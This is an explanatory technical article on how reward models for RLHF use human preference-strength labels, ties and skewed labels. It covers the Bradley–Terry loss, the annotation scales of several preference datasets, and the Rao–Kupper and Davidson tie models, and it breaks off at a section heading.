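# Preference-strength labels in human comparison data for reward models, and the effect of skewed labels

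## How pairwise preferences train a reward model

A reward model learns from human comparisons to give a piece of text a single score for quality. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shapes a language model's behaviour when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps: developers train a language model to answer users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

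The reward model learns from human judgements collected in the middle step. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Often the annotator also records how much better it is, or how confident they are that it is better. This graded answer is the strength label. The standard training loss does not use this label because of the statistical model behind the loss.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

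The modern form of the method goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who trained simulated robots and Atari players in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which showed the better behaviour. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate. A score depends on a private standard, which varies between annotators and can drift over a working day, whereas a comparison only requires the annotator to judge the two responses against each other.

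The evidence that people judge pairs more reliably than they rate single outputs is mixed. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 students rate 800 machine translations on a five-point scale and 14 others judge the same translations in pairs. Agreement between raters was almost identical, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for pairs (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Standardising each rater's scores, to remove personal habits such as never giving a 5, raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. Raters found pairs slightly easier and were somewhat more consistent with their own earlier answers when judging them, though the difference in consistency was not statistically significant. Models that learned from the standardised ratings also tracked translation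 quality better than models that learned from pairs. The study was small and used single sentences, so its results may not hold for long chatbot answers.

Separate ratings and side-by-side comparisons may not measure the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators saw pairs of responses side by side and scored each response from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the winner implied by these scores did not match the winner implied by separate ratings of the same responses. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. Comparisons have nonetheless become the common practice.

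### From a preference pair to a loss

A preference pair used in training consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of a Reddit post. They built their reward model by adding a small layer that outputs one number to a language model that could already summarise. The model scores each response separately, given the prompt. The score gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score.

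To learn from a choice, the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 100%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Only differences count, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

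*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution. If that difference is Gaussian instead, the result is the closely related Thurstone model. The logistic curve is therefore partly a convenience, and its exact shape is not an established fact about how people choose.

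Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ(score gap).

The derivative of this loss with respect to the score gap is σ(score gap) − 1. It is always negative, so every training step on a pair, taken alone, tends to widen the gap. How hard it pushes depends on the gap the model already has:

| Score gap | Predicted chance that the chosen response wins | Loss | Gradient with respect to the gap |
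|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | −0.047 |

At a gap of 0, the model scores both responses equally and the push is 0.5. At a gap of 1 the push has fallen by nearly half, and at a gap of 3 it is less than a tenth of its starting size. A pair that the model ranks incorrectly, with a gap of −1, has a loss of 1.313 and a push of 0.731. Training thus concentrates on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally. The push never reaches zero, however, so widening the gap always reduces the loss further.

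The gradient in the table only partly determines how much the model changes. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of an update also grows with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. Two programs that differ only in a single fatal bug have nearly the same representation, so the pair produces a weak update even when the model ranks it wrongly. Neither the gradient nor the distance depends on how strongly the annotator preferred one response.

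### How the scores train a language model

Once trained, the reward model stands in for the annotators. The simplest use is to generate several responses to a prompt, score them all and keep the best. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used this total reward:

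R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the language model being trained and π₀ the same model before reinforcement learning. The second term penalizes drifting from the starting model, and β sets its weight. The penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

Picking the best of several responses to one prompt requires only that the scores put them in the right order. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, because it averages rewards over many prompts and weighs them against the penalty. A gap of 3 on one prompt can outweigh gaps of 1 on two others.

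### What binarising discards

Binarising means keeping only which response the annotator preferred and discarding the strength label. Lambert describes this as the most common practice, even when annotators gave their preferences on a graded scale.

Suppose an annotator marks the tidier of two accurate replies as slightly better, then marks a correct medicine dose as much better than a dangerous one. Binarising removes these strength labels and leaves each record with only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. If the reward model starts with a reward gap of 0 for both pairs, each pair has a loss of 0.693 and a gradient of −0.5 with respect to that gap, even though the annotator's preference was much stronger in the second pair.

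Researchers disagree about whether this loss is serious. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, since the aim is to identify good ones when the system is in use. However, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that sees only which response won can always find the most preferred language model among those it could produce. This is because improving a language model involves trade-offs between prompts. Fixing a medical error on one prompt may make the responses to two others less polished, and a record of wins and losses doesn't show how large the gain is relative to the losses. Sun and colleagues' argument is sound for choosing among answers to a single prompt, while the proof applies to training one language model for all prompts. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how much binarising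 the labels reduces quality on an ordinary dataset.

### Strength without a strength label

A binarised dataset can still carry information about strength if people judge the same pair many times. Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 73 choose A. In training, those 73 records raise the reward gap between A and B, and the other 27 lower it. The two effects balance where σ(gap) = 0.73, which is a gap of about 1. If 95 annotators had chosen A, the gap would be about 3. In general, the fitted gap is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of votes for A. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses this vote share directly as a soft label, a target probability that replaces a certain win or loss.

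Related comparisons can also help, because gaps add up under the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and A should beat C about 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, produced data with this structure by ranking four to nine responses per prompt. Lambert notes that a ranking gives every possible pair, which means 6 pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. But each ranking contains only one annotator's judgement of each pair, so it links the responses without showing what share of annotators prefer one to another.

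Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public arenas, where visitors vote between anonymous chatbots. One arena had gathered over 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, so each had been compared more than 26,000 times on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show that fitting scores to a single comparison can produce an infinite gap between two responses. If the true gap is 1, the better response wins with probability 0.73 and the loss is smallest when the fitted gap is infinite; otherwise, the worse response wins and the fitted gap goes to minus infinity. Many comparisons of the same pair would bring the estimate close to 1. Their example lets each response's score vary freely, whereas a real reward model computes scores from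 text and so cannot change every gap independently. Developers also commonly stop after one pass through the data to limit overfitting.

Computing scores from text also makes it possible to learn from single judgements. Suppose annotators reject responses with invented facts 95% of the time and responses with a clumsy opening 60% of the time. A reward model that detects both faults can learn a score gap near 3 for the first and near 0.4 for the second, even if no pair appears twice. This works only to the extent that the model detects what the pairs have in common and the data link them. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify the connections between comparisons as one of two factors that govern how much data is needed.

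Even when known exactly, vote share is an imperfect measure of preference strength, because it reflects how reliably people agree on which response is better more than how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice. Almost everybody rejects both, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns them nearly the same reward gap, even though the medical advice matters far more.

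Disagreement between annotators makes preference strength even harder to infer. A 70–30 split may come from annotators who are all unsure, or from two groups with firm and opposite preferences, in which case it would be wrong to read the split as a mild preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a formal version of this problem, in which pairwise choices alone cannot identify the underlying spread of preferences when annotators differ. A strength label records one person's judgment of one pair, but people may interpret the scale differently and have different habits in using it.

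### Three quantities called "margin"

Papers on reward models use the word "margin" for three different quantities. The first is the strength label, such as "much better", which an annotator gives to a pair of responses and which stays fixed once recorded. The second is the score gap, the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, which changes during training. The third is the loss margin, a number that a developer may derive from the strength label and subtract from the score gap inside the loss. For example, if the developer converts "much better" to a loss margin of 1, the loss becomes −log σ(score gap − 1). If the model scores the responses at 2.4 and 0.9, the score gap is 1.5, and the loss is 0.20 without the loss margin and 0.47 with it. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart more strongly when the loss margin is included.

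Papers use "margin" for different quantities. In Lambert's example, the chosen response is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, and the margin of 3 both records human opinion and serves as a term in the loss. *Think, then Score* (2026), on reward models for video, uses "margin error" for 1 − σ(score gap), which depends on the model's own scores. Xie and colleagues list two methods under the name, one that subtracts the number inside the loss and another that multiplies the whole loss by it. The multiplier is better called a loss weight, since it changes how much a pair counts but not the preferred score gap. A report of "large margins" may therefore mean that annotators had strong preferences or that the model scored the two responses far apart, and neither implies the other.

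### Label skew

Label skew means that one or two strength levels hold most of the pairs. For example, labels on a four-level scale from "barely better" to "much better" are skewed if 800 of 1,000 pairs are labeled "slightly better". Skew can reflect accurate labeling, because two responses from the same language model are often close in quality and honest annotators will then use the weak levels often. It can also come from a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, and the counts alone are not enough to identify the cause.

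Skew is easy to confuse with position bias, a tendency to favour the response shown first or the one shown second. Many interfaces put both answers on one scale, from "first much better" to "second much better", so one chart shows both patterns. In the example above, the first and second responses might each win 500 times, which would be heavy skew with no sign of position bias. In another dataset, the first response might win 700 of 1,000 comparisons while each of the four strength levels holds 250 pairs. If the display order was random, this dataset has position bias without skew.

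Binarising the preference data removes label skew but not position bias, because position bias changes which response is recorded as chosen. Label skew can therefore affect a reward model only if the developer uses the strength labels, either in the loss or to decide which pairs to keep.

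## How datasets record the strength of a preference

Since 2020, the main human preference datasets have differed in how they word the question about preference strength, how many levels they offer, and how they combine several people's answers. A 2 in one dataset therefore need not mean the same as a 2 in another. Some public releases also leave out the strength labels that were collected.

### The main scales from 2020 to 2025

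In OpenAI's summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The annotators then compared the two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other. Because the scale covers both directions, the strength label is the distance from the middle. For example, a 2 and an 8 express equal confidence in opposite winners. OpenAI's released records store the answer in a field called "confidence", next to the choice.

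To check how far they could trust these answers, the researchers also judged some of the pairs themselves. For each annotator, they worked out the point on the scale above which that person's choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time on average. Separate thresholds allow for different habits, since a cautious annotator's 7 may be as reliable as a bold annotator's 9. When the researchers selected reward models, they tested them only on labels above these thresholds.

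Anthropic collected its dataset through open-ended conversations in which crowdworkers saw two replies at each turn and indicated how strongly they preferred one (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). According to Lambert, the scale had eight points, four for each reply and none for a tie. In the helpfulness task, workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the "red-teaming" task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so a strong label there means the worker judged that reply much more harmful.

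The helpfulness instructions told workers to click a button near the middle if the two replies were equally helpful or unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems. So a weak label could mean a small difference, no difference, or two bad replies. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons at the weakest level and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. The public data has no strength field, and a copy on the data-sharing site Baselight has only two columns, "chosen" and "rejected".

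Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbots in 2023 and used four named levels to record the strength of each preference. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model and had to choose one. They then labelled their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same scale, except that "marginally better" replaces "negligibly better / unsure". Some Llama 3 records also contain an edited response that ranks above the chosen one, but the label compares only the chosen and rejected responses. Meta released the models but kept the comparisons private.

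NVIDIA published the labels it collected for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Annotators chose a number from −3 to 3, excluding 0, which gave them three grades of preference for each response. The researchers left out an "equally good" option to discourage annotators from staying neutral and to make them look harder at small differences. Unlike Anthropic's workers, annotators who saw two very bad responses did not have to record that judgement as a weak preference, because they could mark that neither response was valid.

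Three to five people judged each HelpSteer2 pair. The researchers kept the three answers closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. Otherwise, they rounded the mean of the three to a whole number and used it as the label. Answers of 1, 2 and 2 have a mean of 1.67, so the label is 2. The researchers would drop a pair with answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 because the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) span four points.

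Annotators could not choose 0, but this procedure can produce it. For example, answers of −1, −1 and 1 have a mean of −0.33, which rounds to 0. The spread limit removes all wider disagreements about which response is better, so a 0 in the final data always means that some annotators slightly preferred one response and some slightly preferred the other, not that they agreed the responses were equal.

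The clean-up also makes the labels look more reliable than the raw answers were. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Agreement was 0.489 for the raw answers, 0.843 after they removed outlying answers and widely split pairs, and 0.878 without the zeros. Some of that rise is automatic, because they had removed the answers that disagreed most.

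MultiPref, another public dataset, has a coarser scale but records more about each judgement. It contains 10,461 pairs, each with four annotations, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*). Annotators could declare a tie or record a "clear" or "slight" preference. The dataset also includes their separate preferences on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, their justifications, and the time they spent.

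In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) returned to NVIDIA's earlier scale for a dataset more than four times as large, with 40,476 pairs across general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks. They applied the same averaging and spread limit, but removed the whole pair if any annotator found neither response valid. The public release includes pairs with an overall label of 0, which they did not use to train reward models.

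| Dataset | Year | What annotators graded | Levels | Strength label public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | Confidence | Nine points, covering both directions | Yes |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 2022 | Strength of preference | Eight points, four for each response | No |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Degree of preference, with doubt in the lowest level | Significantly better; better; slightly better; negligibly better / unsure | No |
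| Llama 3 | 2024 | How much more they preferred the winner | Significantly better; better; slightly better; marginally better | No |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | How much better | Much better (±3); better (±2); slightly better (±1); neither response valid | Yes |
| MultiPref | 2024 | Strength of preference | Clear; slight; tie | Yes |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | How much better | Same as HelpSteer2-Preference | Yes |

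Anthropic and Meta have not released their strength labels (last column), so nobody outside those companies can test what the labels would add to a reward model. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Researchers who need real strength labels therefore tend to reuse the same few datasets. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which proposes a way to train on graded labels, uses both HelpSteer datasets and describes them as having seven levels from −3 to 3. The averaged labels do have seven levels, but annotators chose from six grades that did not include 0. A 0 comes from averaging the grades of annotators who disagreed about which response was better, so a training method that treats 0 as a separate level would be learning from that disagreement.

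### "How much better" and "how sure"

An annotator can be certain which response is better even when the difference is small. Suppose two recipes are identical except that one gives the oven temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Almost anyone would be sure that this recipe is better but would call it only slightly better.

An annotator can also be unsure which response is better when the difference in quality is large. Suppose two translations of a rental contract differ only in the notice a tenant must give, which is 30 days in one and 90 days in the other. One translation is badly wrong, but an annotator with a weak grasp of the original language may be only 60% sure which. The annotator should report low confidence, but it isn't obvious how much better they should rate the translation they chose. If the correct translation is worth 5 points more on some scale of quality, they could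 reasonably report 5, the difference if their choice is right, or 1, the average after allowing for a 40% chance that their choice is 5 points worse.

In Llama 2, an annotator who is certain that the recipes differ negligibly and an annotator who is unsure about the contract would both choose the lowest level, "negligibly better / unsure". If the developer then gives that level a small loss margin, training treats both pairs as close in quality, which is right for the recipes but wrong for the contract. Llama 3's lowest level, "marginally better", does not mention uncertainty, but an unsure annotator must still choose one of the four levels and may well choose that one, so the data can still mix the two cases.

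The Bradley–Terry model uses a single score gap to represent both how confident an annotator is and how much better one response is, so it cannot distinguish the two. A developer who uses strength labels has to decide which one they measure. A confidence rating resembles a probability and fits naturally as a soft label, provided that annotators who report 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A rating of how much better a response is describes the size of the gap, so it suits a loss margin better.

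Confidence is also easier to check than strength of preference. Stiennon and colleagues could compare each annotator's confidence with how often that person agreed with the researchers. No similar test exists for a label like "much better", because agreement on which response is better doesn't show whether the difference is large. A second annotator can label the strength of preference for the same pair, but matching labels may only mean that both people use the words in the same way.

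In practice the two quantities often move together. Meta found that annotators agreed more often when the responses were more distinct, as one would expect if most large differences are also easy to see. A dataset that mixes the two questions may therefore work reasonably well on ordinary pairs. Mixing them is most harmful when mistakes are serious and hard to detect, as in the contract example.

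### Scales published in 2026

Datasets from 2026 still have no common wording for preference strength. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and language models at emotional support, has human judges rate pairs of responses on a five-point preference scale. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, uses a forced choice with three grades: "much", "clearly" and "slightly" better. It calls these confidence levels, but "much better" describes the size of a difference, and "clearly better" could describe either size or confidence. The benchmark stores the grades as 3, 2 and 1 and uses them as weights in one calculation, but its Bradley–Terry rankings use only the winner.

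Two other projects ask annotators about confidence in a separate question. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test language models, six annotators compared responses to coding prompts from the viewpoint of a described user. They gave an overall preference and then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators had to choose between two research reports and could then rate their confidence on the same three levels. A low rating only sent the pair back for another round of annotation. The training label came from a majority vote among at least three people, and the data doesn't include confidence as a measure of strength.

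These designs avoid Llama 2's ambiguity, but neither records how much better the winner is. An annotator could rate both the size of the preference and their confidence in it, for example by marking the contract translation "much better" with low confidence. This would take more time per pair, and the developer would have to fit two numbers into a loss that usually takes one.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a rare check on whether strength labels stay stable over time. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared responses written with and without access to personal information about them. The five options were "much better" and "slightly better" for each response, and "about the same". Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 cases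 (73.9%) they had first labeled "much better" and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had labeled "slightly better".

The result suggests that strong labels are more reliable, but the evidence is weak. With so few repeats, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The counting method also favours strong labels. A participant who moved one step from "much better" to "slightly better" counted as consistent because they still preferred the same response, while one who moved one step from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent.

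### Strength derived from separate ratings

The difference between two responses' ratings can stand in for a strength label, even if nobody was asked how strong the preference was. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) collects such ratings from a language model, which scores each response separately from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. It uses the scores to decide which response is labeled as chosen, but their difference could also indicate the strength of the preference.

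Rating each response separately takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. For five responses to one prompt, five ratings give a winner and a difference for all ten possible pairs, while direct comparison would take ten judgements. Ratings on separate qualities can also show where a difference comes from, for instance that the winner was more truthful but no more helpful.

Whole-number ratings hide small differences between responses. Two responses rated 3 for helpfulness have a derived strength of 0, even if every annotator would prefer the same one. HelpSteer2-Preference allows a direct check, because its annotators rated both responses on a five-point scale and then compared them. Wang and colleagues found that annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. They take this as support for their view that comparison separates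 responses more finely than rating does.

The 45.5% figure has to be compared with chance agreement, however, because annotators couldn't declare a tie. Suppose they saw no difference and picked one of the two "slightly better" options at random. Three annotators would all pick the same response 25% of the time. With four annotators, the closest three answers, which are the ones kept, would all agree 62.5% of the time, since only a two–two split prevents it. With five annotators, they would always agree. Some of the 45.5% may therefore be chance agreement, and how much depends on how many people judged each pair. The finding is consistent with real preferences that the ratings didn't capture, but it doesn't establish that annotators had such a preference in nearly half of equally rated pairs.

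Across the whole HelpSteer2 dataset, derived and stated strength agree closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the preference label. The ratings differ by one point in 58.0% of the slight preferences and by three or four points in 93.4% of the strongest. In *Peering Through Preferences*, by contrast, the two methods often disagreed about the winner. One likely reason is that HelpSteer2's annotators saw both responses and rated them just before stating a preference, so they could keep their answers consistent. People who rate a response without seeing the other one can't do this.

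Derived strength is therefore best justified when annotators rate the two responses together. Even then, Wang and colleagues report that preferences they converted from ratings worked comparatively poorly in early training experiments. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time have different expectations from people who know they must rank them.

Another design compares preferences by strength. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives GPT-4.1 two preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and has it pick the stronger preference. The instructions define a stronger preference as one with a larger discrepancy between the two responses. The labeller doesn't need its own standard of what counts as "much better", but it has to read four responses and up to two prompts for each judgement. The resulting labels show which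 preference is stronger, but not by how much.

### Agreement and response time

Developers can also infer the strength of a preference from how people answered. Kaufmann and colleagues take this approach because a stated label requires extra work from annotators and depends on how well people can judge their own preferences. From MultiPref, they use the agreement among annotators and how long each one took to answer.

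Agreement is the share-of-votes idea from Bradley–Terry training, but Kaufmann and colleagues combine it with the stated labels. Each clear preference counts 1 and each slight preference 0.5, with a plus sign for votes in favour of the chosen response and a minus sign for votes against it. Ties count 0. The score is the total divided by the number of annotations:

agreement = [(clear for − clear against) + 0.5 × (slight for − slight against)] / N.

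Four clear votes for the same response give a score of 1, the maximum. Four slight votes give 0.5, as do two clear votes with two ties, or two clear votes with one slight vote each way. The formula thus gives the same strength to a mild preference that all annotators share and a firm preference that only half of them hold. Averaging in the HelpSteer datasets similarly mixes strength with agreement, though the spread limit there removes the sharpest disagreements.

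The main obstacle to using agreement is that it requires several annotations per pair. With four annotations per pair, the same number of judgements covers only a quarter as many pairs as with one. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison for this reason, even though they found that taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

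Annotation software can record response time automatically, at no extra cost. Psychologists often model a choice as a gradual build-up of evidence that ends when one option is far enough ahead. Evidence builds up faster when the options differ more, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference. But people also answer quickly when they read fast, the responses are short, or the task is simple. An annotator who takes 40 seconds to compare two long essays may have a stronger preference than one who takes 20 seconds to compare two short jokes.

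Kaufmann and colleagues try to remove these influences by comparing times only within groups. They sort the pairs by annotator and into eight bands of text length, and assume only that a shorter time within a group means a stronger preference, so they never have to convert seconds into a score gap. But MultiPref's recorded times also include answering the additional questions and writing justifications, which grouping cannot correct for. This may explain why response time was a poor signal in the team's training experiments.

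Response time, like vote share, reflects how sure annotators are more than how much better one response is. Annotators would judge the two recipes quickly and almost unanimously, but would hesitate and disagree over the two contracts. A developer who turned either signal into a loss margin would therefore train the reward model to score the recipes far apart and the contracts close together.

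## How ties are collected and modelled

Annotators sometimes see no real difference between two responses. Developers have to decide whether annotators can record a tie and how to handle ties in the training loss. Both decisions affect the score gaps a reward model learns, because a tie is evidence that the gap is small.

### Whether annotators may declare a tie

Meta's Llama 2 project and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference used forced choice, which Wang and colleagues adopted to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior".

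The argument against forced choice is that some pairs are equal, so the recorded winner is only a guess. HelpSteer2-Preference gives this some support. In 22% of the pairs left after the spread limit, the averaged label was 0 because annotators had split over the winner. Wang and colleagues dropped these pairs before training because they might add noise. With only one annotator per pair, they could not have identified these pairs, because the guesses would have looked like ordinary "slightly better" labels.

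HelpSteer2 instructed annotators to break ties by preferring the shorter response, and to use their own judgment if the lengths also matched. Random guesses tend to cancel out over many pairs, but this rule consistently favours the shorter response, so a reward model can learn from it that shorter is better. The rule also makes annotators agree on pairs they consider equal, which may explain some of their consistent preferences between equally rated responses.

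Other projects allow ties. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two video clips as equally good, with a separate option for clips they could not compare. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, used a five-point scale with "Equally good" in the middle. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between anonymous chatbots, also lets them choose a tie.

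A tie can also mean that both responses are useless. The HelpSteer2 guidelines reserve the answer "Neither response is valid" for egregious problems. If both responses do what the prompt asked without a critical error, annotators must choose one, even if both could be much better. Wang and colleagues excluded the "neither" answers from their averages. Fewer than 10% of pairs had under three usable judgements, either because of these exclusions or because annotators skipped the task.

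A separate "both bad" option helps with cleaning the data, but it can't teach a Bradley–Terry reward model that both responses are bad. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a tie between two excellent responses and a tie between two useless ones give the same training signal. The model learns to give useless responses low scores from comparisons in which they lose to better ones.

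### What training does with a tie

The simplest approach is to discard tied pairs, as NVIDIA did with pairs whose labels averaged zero. The main alternative is a soft label of 0.5, which gives each response a 50% target probability of winning. Christiano and colleagues used it for clips marked equally good, and discarded pairs that contractors couldn't compare. Nakano and colleagues also used it for ties in WebGPT. They merged "much better" with "better", so their reward model learned from ties but not from how strongly a response was preferred.

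Leaderboards often count a tie as half a win for each side. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe this as the earlier treatment of Chatbot Arena votes. In a Bradley–Terry loss, half a win each and a 0.5 soft label are the same thing. Let d be the score of response A minus the score of response B. The loss for a tie is then

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

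and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − ½. This is positive when A scores higher, negative when B scores higher, and zero when the scores are equal. Training moves against the derivative, so it always pulls the gap towards zero:

| Score gap d | Gradient if A is recorded as the winner | Gradient if B is recorded as the winner | Gradient with a 0.5 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | +0.500 | 0 |
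| 1 | −0.269 | +0.731 | +0.231 |
| 3 | −0.047 | +0.953 | +0.453 |

The last column is the average of the two before it, so if annotators settle ties at random, forced choice has the same average effect as a 0.5 label but is much noisier. At a gap of 0, the soft label doesn't change the scores, while each random choice pushes them apart with a force of 0.5 in a random direction. These pushes cancel over a very large dataset, but in a small one the reward model may learn to reward a feature that the winners share by chance.

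Discarding ties avoids the noise, but it also removes the examples that pull the score difference towards zero, so nothing in the data stops the model from scoring two equal responses far apart. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. This was about simulated Atari comparisons, where two clips often both earned no points. If nearly every pair were tied, the model would learn that most clips are equal and would have few examples of what makes one better.

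Christiano and colleagues also assumed that contractors answer at random 10% of the time. This changes the predicted chance of a win from σ(d) to 0.9σ(d) + 0.05, which cannot exceed 95%. The adjustment suits careless mistakes, which can happen on any pair, better than forced guesses, which occur mostly when the responses are close.

### Two models that give ties a probability

The Bradley–Terry model divides all the probability between two possible winners, so it has no separate outcome for the ties that are labelled 0.5. Two older extensions add a tie as a third outcome. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes both and applies them to language models.

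Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, starts from the limits of perception. A judge perceives the difference between two items with some random error, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(d − α)
P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)
P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins).

If α is 0, ties have zero probability and the model becomes Bradley–Terry. The values −α and +α act as two cutpoints, and the same approach works for scales with many strength levels if more cutpoints are added.

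Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a rule about odds. It requires that the odds of A beating B, among comparisons with a winner, stay the same as in Bradley–Terry. It then makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which is the square root of their product. With ν setting how common ties are, these requirements give

P(A wins) = 1 / D
P(B wins) = e^(−d) / D
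P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) / D,

where D = 1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2).

To compare the models, suppose that half of all comparisons between equal responses end in a tie, as Chen and colleagues assumed in their experiments. This sets α to log 3, or about 1.10, and ν to 1:

| Score gap d | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rao–Kupper | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0 | Davidson | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
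| 1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 |
| 1 | Davidson | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 |
| 3 | Rao–Kupper | 0.870 | 0.114 | 0.016 |
| 3 | Davidson | 0.668 | 0.298 | 0.033 |

The example sets both models to the same tie rate at a gap of 0. As the gap grows, ties become rare much faster under Rao–Kupper. At a gap of 3, about one comparison in nine is a tie under Rao–Kupper, compared with three in ten under Davidson.

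The Davidson and Rao–Kupper models also differ on the comparisons that have a winner. At a gap of 1, Davidson gives A 73% of the wins, the same as Bradley–Terry. Rao–Kupper gives A 81%, because a judge who names a winner only after seeing a clear difference picks the wrong one less often.

Both models pull the scores of a tied pair together. At a score gap of 1, the gradient on a tie is 0.37 under Rao–Kupper, 0.23 with the 0.5 label, and 0.12 under Davidson. Both models also change what the reward model learns from wins. Under Rao–Kupper, the loss for a win is −log σ(d − α), which is the Bradley–Terry loss with a loss margin of α on every pair. A developer who subtracts a fixed loss margin is therefore using the Rao–Kupper loss for wins without the ties that would balance it.

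### Whether leaving out ties distorts learned strength

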